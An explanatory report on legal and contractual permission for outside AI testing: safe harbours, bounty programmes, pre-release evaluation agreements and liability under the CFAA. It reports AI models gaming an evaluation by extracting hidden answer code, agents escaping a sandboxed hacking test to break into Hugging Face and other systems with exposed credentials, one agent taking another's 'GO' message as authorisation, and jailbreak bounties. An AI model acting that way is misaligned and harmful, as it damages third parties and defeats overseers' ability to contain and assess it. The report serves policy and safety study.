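A promise not to sue does not stop a company from suspending a researcher's account. The technical safe harbour therefore commits the company to make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, to hear appeals, and to restore wrongly suspended accounts. The company also promises not to limit research because the results might go against its interests.

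Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted bodies such as universities could approve researchers in advance. Each body would have its own API keys, which identify who sent each request, and would answer for any misuse traced to them. The University of Michigan played a similar role in research on Meta's social-media data. A company unwilling to let outside bodies approve researchers could instead review suspensions through a transparent appeals process.

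An appendix to the paper sketches how a company could combine advance registration with a review of flagged accounts. Researchers register their names, institution, API key, topics and timetable before they begin. If the company's systems flag an unregistered account, the company can suspend it. If the account is registered, the company checks whether a recognised institution stands behind it, whether the violations match the declared topics and dates, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. The company may still suspend an account that passes these checks, but it then explains why to the institution or the researcher's supervisor. Ideally, an independent reviewer hears any appeal within a fixed period, such as 30 days.

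Developers worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise depends on what people do, not on what they call themselves. Anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules gets no protection, and a court can establish afterwards whether they did. A fraudster would still face the same legal threat as before.

The reply is convincing about lawsuits, which come after the event. It is weaker about account access, because a platform has to decide whether to keep answering while the person is still asking, and a lawsuit is not much use against an anonymous criminal abroad. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two groups apart is the hard part of a technical safe harbour, and that the trade-off between wider testing and misuse needs more evidence. Their main answer to the first problem is registration, but an independent artist like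 Southen may have no university to vouch for him.

### What has changed since

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. In June 2024 three of the group took the argument to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), writing that companies were implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who exposed safety flaws.

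Anthropic began to reward some of the testing that its security programme excluded. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced an initiative on universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many topics. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard system, in a round concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has since made the search for universal jailbreaks permanent through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes as invite-only.

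These programmes pay for the flaws that worry the company most. They offer little to a university team that wants to know how often a model writes a convincing phishing email, since the team may not need a universal jailbreak and may not have been invited. Anthropic's general bug bounty doesn't help either, because the version it published on 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations.

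A second paper by Longpre and other colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), focused on handling the flaws testers find rather than on protecting testers. It proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, so that companies could reproduce and rank them, and disclosure programmes that cover more than security flaws. It also called for a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. At present, researchers have to do this themselves. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation.

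### Kinds of written permission

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a standing public statement of which systems outsiders may examine and how they should report flaws. A bug bounty adds payment. A negotiated agreement is a private contract with a named tester. HackerOne publishes template wording that its customers can adopt, and on 20 January 2026 it announced a version for AI, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026).

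| | Who can rely on it | What it usually permits | Main weakness for AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | Anyone who follows it | Looking for security flaws in the company's own systems | Often leaves out the model's behaviour |
| Bug bounty | Anyone, or invited researchers | The same, with rewards for valid reports | Pays only for flaws the company has chosen to list |
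| Negotiated agreement | The people or organisation it names | Whatever the parties agree, including work on unreleased models | The company picks the tester and may control publication |
| HackerOne's AI text | Researchers in programmes that adopt it | Probing model behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness | Adds no model to the programme's scope |

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, its guidance for 2026, lists the June 2024 memo and the 2025 flaw-reporting paper among the recommendations behind the AI text. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the AI text also builds on the Justice Department's charging policy and the company's older safe harbour for conventional security research. New programmes get the older text by default, but a company must opt in to the AI version, and only HackerOne's staff can then switch it off.

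Anthropic's safe harbour applies only if, "in our sole determination", the researcher made a good-faith effort. HackerOne's guidance, by contrast, advises companies not to decide alone what counts as good faith. It says the company and the researcher should try to agree, and should look to best practices and standards if they can't. It also advises companies not to remove protection retroactively.

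HackerOne's approach is fairer to the researcher, but it may give less certainty in AI than in ordinary security work. Security researchers have had years to settle how much of a system they may look at and how long to wait before publishing. Longpre and colleagues found that AI testers had no such settled practice and differed over whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts.

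### What each clause does

Testers first need to check whether the person granting permission has the authority to do so. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers systems "owned, operated, or controlled by us" and excludes its suppliers' systems, even those at an Anthropic web address. Relying on an informal email from an engineer is also risky, because the engineer may have no authority to waive the company's terms.

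The permission should also identify the models and accounts it covers. Anthropic requires bounty hunters to register with a HackerOne email address and to label their requests, which helps it tell them from attackers. The same rule could spoil the fraud study, because a company that knows which accounts belong to the team can treat them differently, and the team would no longer be measuring what an ordinary fraudster gets. Instead, a university office could hold the list of accounts and disclose it only if the company flagged one of them.

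Company policies on testing methods tend to focus on what testers must not do. Anthropic's bounty rules prohibit flooding its systems with traffic, tricking its employees and attacking other people's accounts. A team testing a model's behaviour also needs explicit permission to ask for forbidden outputs. GitHub, the software-hosting company, gives researchers a limited exemption from its site policies for work within its bounty programme. Anthropic's bounty policy contains no such express waiver.

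Companies can change a public policy at any time. Anthropic promises that the old version will still cover flaws reported before a change, but a researcher who is still testing when the policy changes has no such assurance for flaws they haven't yet reported. A negotiated agreement can fix this with a start date, an end date and a notice period.

Rules written for security research can be unworkable for a study of model outputs. Anthropic tells bounty hunters not to "retain any data that you collect". This makes sense for a customer's files, but if the rule applied to the fraud study, the team could not keep the model's answers, which are the study's results. Permission for behavioural testing therefore has to distinguish the team's own prompts and the model's replies from information about other people.

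Reporting clauses are similarly biased towards single faults. Anthropic wants one vulnerability per report, with steps to reproduce it, and promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. But a finding that a model helps with fraud in one attempt out of ten is a rate, which no single prompt will reproduce.

The publication clause may matter most to an academic team. Anthropic states that it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But researchers must wait for its written confirmation, and the policy sets no deadline for that. Read literally, the policy lets the company delay publication indefinitely by not replying. A 90-day period, which Longpre and colleagues describe as usual, would give both sides a definite date.

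The company will also want to be able to withdraw permission so that it can stop a test at once if something dangerous happens. But the tester needs to know that work already done will stay protected.

Companies' promises not to sue researchers differ in their details. Anthropic promises not to take legal action, subject to its own legal obligations. GitHub also promises not to notify law enforcement about accidental or good-faith violations of its policy. IBM (2025) uses the Justice Department's definition of good faith but adds IBM to those the researcher must avoid harming. A company could interpret such harm to include an embarrassing result, although it more naturally means damage to systems.

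A statement that the company authorises the research is stronger than a promise not to sue, because it could also help a tester answer a prosecutor under the CFAA. The promise binds only the company, and neither one binds a third party. GitHub partly addresses this by withholding a researcher's identity from an affected third party unless the researcher agrees in writing. Before sharing the substance of a report, it also asks the third party to commit not to take legal action.

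### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026 Anthropic and Cathedral, a security startup, publicly disagreed about whether Cathedral had followed the rules of Anthropic's bounty programme. Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. Its AI agents got into some of Anthropic's internal systems. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that the agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, but not to customers' conversations with Claude or to the model's weights. According to Inc. Russia, Cathedral was working under the bounty programme and reported its findings in early October to Anthropic and the makers of the affected software.

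According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Anthropic also thought Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research.

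The May 2026 bounty policy partly supports each side. It permits researchers to exploit a flaw as far as is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. It also requires a working proof of concept and lets researchers combine flaws to demonstrate their impact. Cathedral could argue that nobody can show salaries and messages are exposed without seeing at least a few of them. But the policy also instructs researchers to avoid accessing data that a flaw exposes, and to avoid the content of any communications unless they come across it inadvertently. On that reading, Cathedral should have stopped once it had shown that it could get in.

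Anthropic's complaint about disclosure has firmer support in the written rules, which require researchers to report any data they access inadvertently. The public record does not settle whether Cathedral left something out. Anthropic may have had its own records to compare with the report. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who said that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

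The affected software came from outside suppliers, which makes permission harder to establish. Anthropic's disclosure policy expressly excludes suppliers' systems. Its bounty policy does not, and it offers a discretionary $100 for flaws that third parties fix in coordination with Anthropic. A reward for reporting a flaw in a supplier's product is not the supplier's consent to test it, although a researcher might take the payment as a sign that such reports are welcome. Anthropic's own research also needs the owner's permission in such cases, as *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed-source software only where the company has obtained authorisation to conduct the research.

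Cathedral's appeal to best practice would have carried weight under HackerOne's guidance, which makes best practice the fallback when the two sides disagree. Under Anthropic's own text, however, Anthropic decides, so it was judging a dispute to which it was a party. Both companies also had money at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells AI security to the US government, so a frightening report helps advertise its services.

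Infobae also describes a case that ended better for the researchers. In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal code repository, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's work for the Washington Post and thought that Cathedral had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have done much better. He could be right on both points even if Cathedral broke the rules, because the value of a finding doesn't show whether the researcher followed them.

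### A sample permission for the account test

The sample below is an illustration, and a lawyer would need to adapt it to the country and the company.

| Clause | Sample wording | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | "The Company operates the Model and authorises the named university team to test it." | Systems that belong to cloud hosts, suppliers or customers |
| Models and accounts | "The team may test the listed public versions through its own paid accounts. The university will keep a list of these accounts and show it to the Company if the Company flags one." | Unreleased models or versions without safeguards |
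| Methods | "The team may request fraudulent messages and may rephrase, translate or disguise its requests, within normal rate limits. It may not send the results to real targets." | Content that is illegal to create, whatever the purpose |
| Dates | "This permission runs from [date] to [date]. Changes to the Company's policies do not affect it." | Changes in the law |
| Data | "The team may keep its prompts and the Model's replies. If it sees another person's private data, it will stop, tell the Company and delete the data." | That person's own legal claims |
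| Reporting and publication | "The team will report serious flaws promptly and may publish 90 days after reporting them. The Company may comment but may not veto publication." | Laws that restrict what anyone may publish |
| Account protection | "The Company will not suspend accounts for permitted tests. If it does so by mistake, it will restore them within five working days." | Suspension by another platform |
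| Legal protection | "The Company waives any conflicting terms of service and will not sue over permitted tests." | Prosecutors, and lawsuits by anyone else |
| Withdrawal and disputes | "The Company may end this permission on 14 days' notice, or at once to prevent serious harm. Tests already done remain protected. An independent reviewer will decide disputes about good faith." | A court's power to reach its own view |

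A company would probably resist the publication clause most, because it would lose control over bad news about its own product. Anthropic has already accepted something close to this clause for METR, but METR is an established evaluator with a continuing relationship with the company, so it has much more bargaining power than a university team with a $20 subscription.

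## Access programmes run by AI developers

Few university teams could negotiate a contract like the sample above. Most outsiders instead use an access programme, in which the developer decides whom to admit and on what terms. Some programmes pay for academics' use of public models. Others unlock abilities that ordinary accounts don't have, or let chosen evaluators test a model before its release.

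The simplest access programmes offer research credits. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program have given researchers free use of models that anyone can buy. Credits would make the account test cheaper, but they do not by themselves waive the usage policy or lift a safeguard, so a team that wants protection for its account still needs a safe harbour.

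### Verified access for security work

A criminal and a security professional may ask a model for the same thing, such as working code that exploits a known flaw. Developers therefore block many of these requests on ordinary accounts but allow them from people who prove their identity and purpose. OpenAI launched its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who do more to show that they are cybersecurity defenders.

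Individual applicants go through a government ID check and other identity checks like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations state who they are and their intended professional use in OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber* form. They must also agree to answer further questions before and after OpenAI admits them. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. Those who don't can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard access.

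If a customer uses its access in breach of the terms of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost, and the usual limit on its liability does not apply. The only exception is for government bodies that cannot legally agree to this. A university's lawyers might well refuse to sign. Applicants who fail the identity check may also never learn why. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, support told one applicant that the scheme allowed no retries or appeals and that staff could not explain the result.

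Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Applicants supply identity details, a description of their security work and a statement that they have the security controls required for the tier they want, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Organisations that use Anthropic's API or enterprise plan can apply for any tier, but independent researchers can get only Defense Access. In July 2026 Anthropic also required members to leave data retention on, so a customer whose account normally stored nothing had to set up a separate workspace. The retained data gives the company a record to examine if it suspects misuse.

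Fintable (2026) reproduces an email in which Anthropic's safeguards team told a customer that it would continue to block some requests, including ransomware development, whatever the customer's status in the programme. Approved customers can ask the company to review a block they think is a mistake.

These limits suit a professional defending a network, but not an evaluator testing whether the model could write ransomware, because the requests that evaluator needs to make stay blocked. An evaluator with verified access can therefore find out what a vetted defender gets from the model, but not the worst the model could do.

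### Contracts for pre-release testing

The nonprofit in the pre-release test needs a different arrangement because it wants to find the worst the model can do. Developers choose their pre-release evaluators and sign a contract with each. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of this work: outsiders may test the model with their own methods, review the company's methods and evidence, or, if they are subject specialists, try realistic tasks and rate the answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model, let them devise their own biology scenarios, and asked how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

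OpenAI chose to have outside assessors review its methods for testing gpt-oss, its open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. It wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain them to be dangerously good at biology or hacking. OpenAI did the retraining itself and shared the results with the assessors over several weeks, because few organisations outside the largest developers have the equipment to repeat such work. Reviewers in this position can point out missing experiments but cannot run them. The assessors' comments did lead OpenAI to change its final procedure.

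All of OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. According to contract extracts the company has published, assessors may use their work for non-commercial research and publication if they reveal no confidential information and get OpenAI's written approval first. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version not publicly available on the proposed publication date, and anything the assessor discovered by using that version.

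This definition could determine whether the public ever hears about the nonprofit's main result. Once the model launches, findings about the released version are no longer confidential on this ground, but findings about the version without safeguards still are, because OpenAI would not normally release that version. OpenAI has a good reason to keep a dangerous answer private, but the clause also covers just saying that the model gave one. Under one of the extracts, the duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, newer models would probably have replaced the tested model.

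### What evaluators have received

Developers usually summarise outside tests in a system card, a document published with a new model that describes its abilities, risks and safeguards. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and some of its own test results. Evaluators working on biology and hacking had versions with and without safeguards, and several other organisations could read the model's raw written reasoning. Reading the reasoning helps them spot when a model deliberately underperforms in a test, which its answers alone may not reveal.

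METR tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's page *METR*, which summarises the system card, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine-learning task, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find and test the same insights.

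System cards include less detail about how long testers had access. SecureBio had Astra for a few days, well short of what AEF-1 says testers often need, but evaluators helped set that benchmark. The nonprofit METR, for example, lists AEF-1 on its *Careers* page among the standards it has contributed to.

METR (2026) gives one of the fuller accounts of access, describing its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding software, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time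 horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, which is beyond what its tasks can reliably measure.

Information from the company therefore mattered more than usual. METR relied partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that the model's skills were not far beyond those of its rivals. It was also reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported bad behaviour by the model inside the company. However, METR warned that later models might learn to hide such behaviour. It said no ordinary pre-release test could rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

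Few sources compare access across companies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a questionnaire asking developers whether outsiders had tested a particular model before release, who they were and which risks they examined. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as launch candidates. Because the companies describe their own practices, the survey can't show whether the evaluators thought the access was adequate.

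METR's list of its own work gives another rough comparison. It includes 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023. METR marks 12 of them as partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models that METR tested without the developers. The list covers only one evaluator's work, and other developers may use other testers. Google and Meta also took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. Still, a nonprofit hoping to run a pre-release test would have more precedents to cite at OpenAI or Anthropic than at other developers.

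### Who controls the report

In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House. NPR reports that they promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord did not say how. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already committed themselves to outside evaluators, were soon arguing with them about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. Both companies disputed this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval of whole reports.

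Agreements announced over the following weeks gave evaluators more freedom than they had in June. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's terms. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms that Apollo published.

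| Assessment | What the evaluator could use | What the company could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, February to March 2026 | The best internal models of four companies, their raw reasoning and non-public information | Withhold its own non-public details, or leave the project without notice |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | Review the text and refuse approval |
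| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Access for six people like that of the company's own risk assessors | Require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff, for a team of six over four months | Ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

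OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from sharing any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, but did not use it in June. METR had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. Because OpenAI could have blocked its conclusions, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

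No company could veto the *Frontier Risk Report*, but any of them could have left at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR had promised not to reveal it if one did. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR also disclosed that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It did both partly to keep good working relationships.

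Anthropic's new terms depend on how well it knows the evaluator. Evaluators in the middle of its three tiers see less than METR but have similar publication rights. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's risk report, after which the company will consider giving it more access. The nonprofit in the pre-release test would presumably start in that tier too. At that stage it would need approval to publish and would have the least reputation to protect it from an unreasonable refusal.

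On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors in OpenAI's November agreements but argued that the agreements don't meet this pledge, since OpenAI decides which resources each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

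Evaluators have set out minimum terms of their own. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September 2026 calling for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that the letter opposed using embedded evaluators that do other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, does not meet that condition. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that reports disclose redactions and limits on access. Neither document binds developers, but a small evaluator can cite them when a company says that its own terms are standard.

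### Should developers choose their evaluators?

Developers have reason to be selective, because a version without safeguards would be valuable to criminals and details of how a company trains its models would be valuable to competitors. Even careful evaluators are attacked. In August 2026 METR's *Updates* disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its access to public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. METR had rules for protecting sensitive material long before the theft. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's staff.

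OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests by two outside evaluators, both of which were using reduced safeguards. It said it would review how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Models have also escaped from developers' own tests, as in the Hugging Face incident. These accidents therefore support stricter conditions on dangerous tests, whoever runs them, but they don't show that the developer should have the final say over who tests.

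Speed is another reason, since a company about to release a model can send it within hours to an evaluator that already has a contract, secure computers and a prepared set of tests. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, treats outside assessment as a supplement to internal teams' work, "where appropriate". It says that outsiders can confirm claims and add independent methods or missing expertise. On this view, the company picks the evaluator as it would any other specialist.

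The company also decides whether to invite an evaluator back. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had worked together before. If a government institute can lose access, so can a nonprofit. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

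METR and Redwood Research have described experiencing this pressure. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

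Security and speed justify letting developers vet evaluators in advance and control how they handle a model. They are much weaker reasons to let developers veto conclusions or drop an evaluator after an unfavourable report. A contract for the pre-release test could let the developer set security rules and remove technical details, while guaranteeing a nonprofit evaluator access to the next few models and letting it say publicly if the developer ended the arrangement early. Such a contract would not help an evaluator that no developer wants to invite.

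### Who inside a company may speak to an evaluator

A company's contract with an evaluator sets out what the evaluator may do with the company's secrets, but doesn't necessarily specify which employees may share them. This became a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

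Balesni also worked on the investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he heard in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

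OpenAI's first statement accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures. On 9 October it said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and declined to discuss individual cases further.

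The public record doesn't settle which account is right. Both could be partly true, because permission to talk to METR doesn't imply permission to share every document with it. OpenAI called its policies clear, but the researchers evidently disagreed. In a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, they asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

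An evaluation contract could meet much of that request. It could specify which staff may speak to the evaluator, what kinds of information they may share, and who decides in doubtful cases. It could also commit the company to not punishing employees who answer within those limits. Private interviews, which METR proposed a few days after the dispute became public, would protect staff further. But Reuters says the companies and evaluators were also discussing having employees watch embedded teams at work to prevent leaks, which would make private interviews impossible.

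Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but METR was among the four organisations that signed agreements in November. Apollo's agreement from the same month gives it access to OpenAI's researchers, but Apollo can publish what it learns from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects both sides from an employee's honest mistake. But if an employee contradicts the company, Apollo can publish what they said only if it finds other evidence.

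## Tests that reach other people's computers

A contract between a developer and an evaluator can settle who may use a model and who may publish the results. But it cannot fully authorise a test of an agent with a network connection, because the agent may reach computers that belong to neither party, and only the owners of those computers can permit that access.

### Whose permission the test needs

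Suppose a nonprofit wants to know whether a developer's agent will attack a company network. It rents servers from a cloud company, builds the network there and connects it to an outside code-sharing service to make the test realistic. The developer can allow the nonprofit to use the model this way, but the cloud company has to allow attacks on the rented machines. Even then, the nonprofit controls only those machines, not the shared hardware and software underneath. The code-sharing service has to agree separately. If it stores other people's files, its agreement lets the agent into the system but may not cover reading or copying those files. The nonprofit can avoid this problem by using invented data.

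An account holder's permission may not be enough if the platform objects. Power Ventures lost to Facebook even though Facebook's users had consented to what it did. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes how a federal trial court relied on that case in March 2026 to bar an AI agent from customers' Amazon accounts. The agent, part of a browser offered by the AI company Perplexity, logged into the accounts and shopped for the customers with their permission but not Amazon's.

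The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August, reasoning that the customers, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It did not hold that customers can overrule a platform. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the opinion was narrow, and a footnote left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service. An evaluator is therefore safer with consent from both the account holder and the platform.

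### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had made the models less likely to refuse and left off the filters it uses in its products, to see the most they could do. The agents could install software packages through an intermediary program but were not supposed to have direct internet access. OpenAI had therefore authorised hacking only inside its own test environment, and no outside company had agreed to be a target.

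The agents got out of the test environment and searched other companies' systems for answers to the tasks they had been given. Some of the login credentials they used belonged to people whose details were already exposed on the internet. Even if someone carelessly leaves their login details in public, they have not consented to anyone using them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces some of the agents' written reasoning. One agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system, then took a "GO" message from another agent as authorisation and continued. The message had no legal value, because only Hugging Face could have given permission.

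OpenAI's technical report and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describe effects on several groups:

| Affected party | What it had permitted | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hacking tests inside the isolated environment | Left the environment and gained administrator access to a research cluster |
| Hugging Face | Ordinary use of its platform | Ran code on dozens of production servers and downloaded four private code repositories |
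| Hugging Face's customers | Storage of their data by Hugging Face | Accessed five datasets that seemed related to the tests, and some records of search queries |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud platform | Public access to a test application | Took control of the application and launched attacks from it, without breaching Modal's own platform |
| Account holders on other services | Nothing, although their credentials were exposed online | Used one account to store credentials and files, and read two others |

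OpenAI had received warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the intermediary program. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

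The three incidents Anthropic disclosed that month began with a misunderstanding. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, an outside evaluator, noticed that Irregular's test environment had a live internet connection. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they were offline. In one scenario, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two victims it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

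### Who "intentionally" accessed the computers?

The CFAA's main offence requires intentional access. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

Above the Law argues from the agents' behaviour that they were trying to enter Hugging Face's system on purpose, and that this intent is enough for the statute. But the statute punishes persons, and in the Perplexity case the Ninth Circuit called the shopping agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On that reasoning, a prosecutor must find the intent in a human being or a company.

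If the agent is a tool, the most obvious defendant is whoever was using it. In an internal test, that is the developer. In the nonprofit's test, it is probably the nonprofit, which set the task and controlled the network, even though the developer may know more about how the model tends to behave.

The Perplexity ruling is of little help to a developer running its own tests. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, because everything went through the customer's computer. The court left open the possibility of a different result for agents with more autonomy or more direct contact with a website. OpenAI's agents worked from OpenAI's systems, with no customer's computer in between. On the other hand, nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to enter Hugging Face,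 whereas Perplexity's customers had told the agent to go to Amazon.

Cohen and colleagues find a precedent in *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. Schneier on Security asks how the OpenAI case differs, since the Morris worm was also an experiment that escaped. One difference is that Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, though not to cause so much damage, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents.

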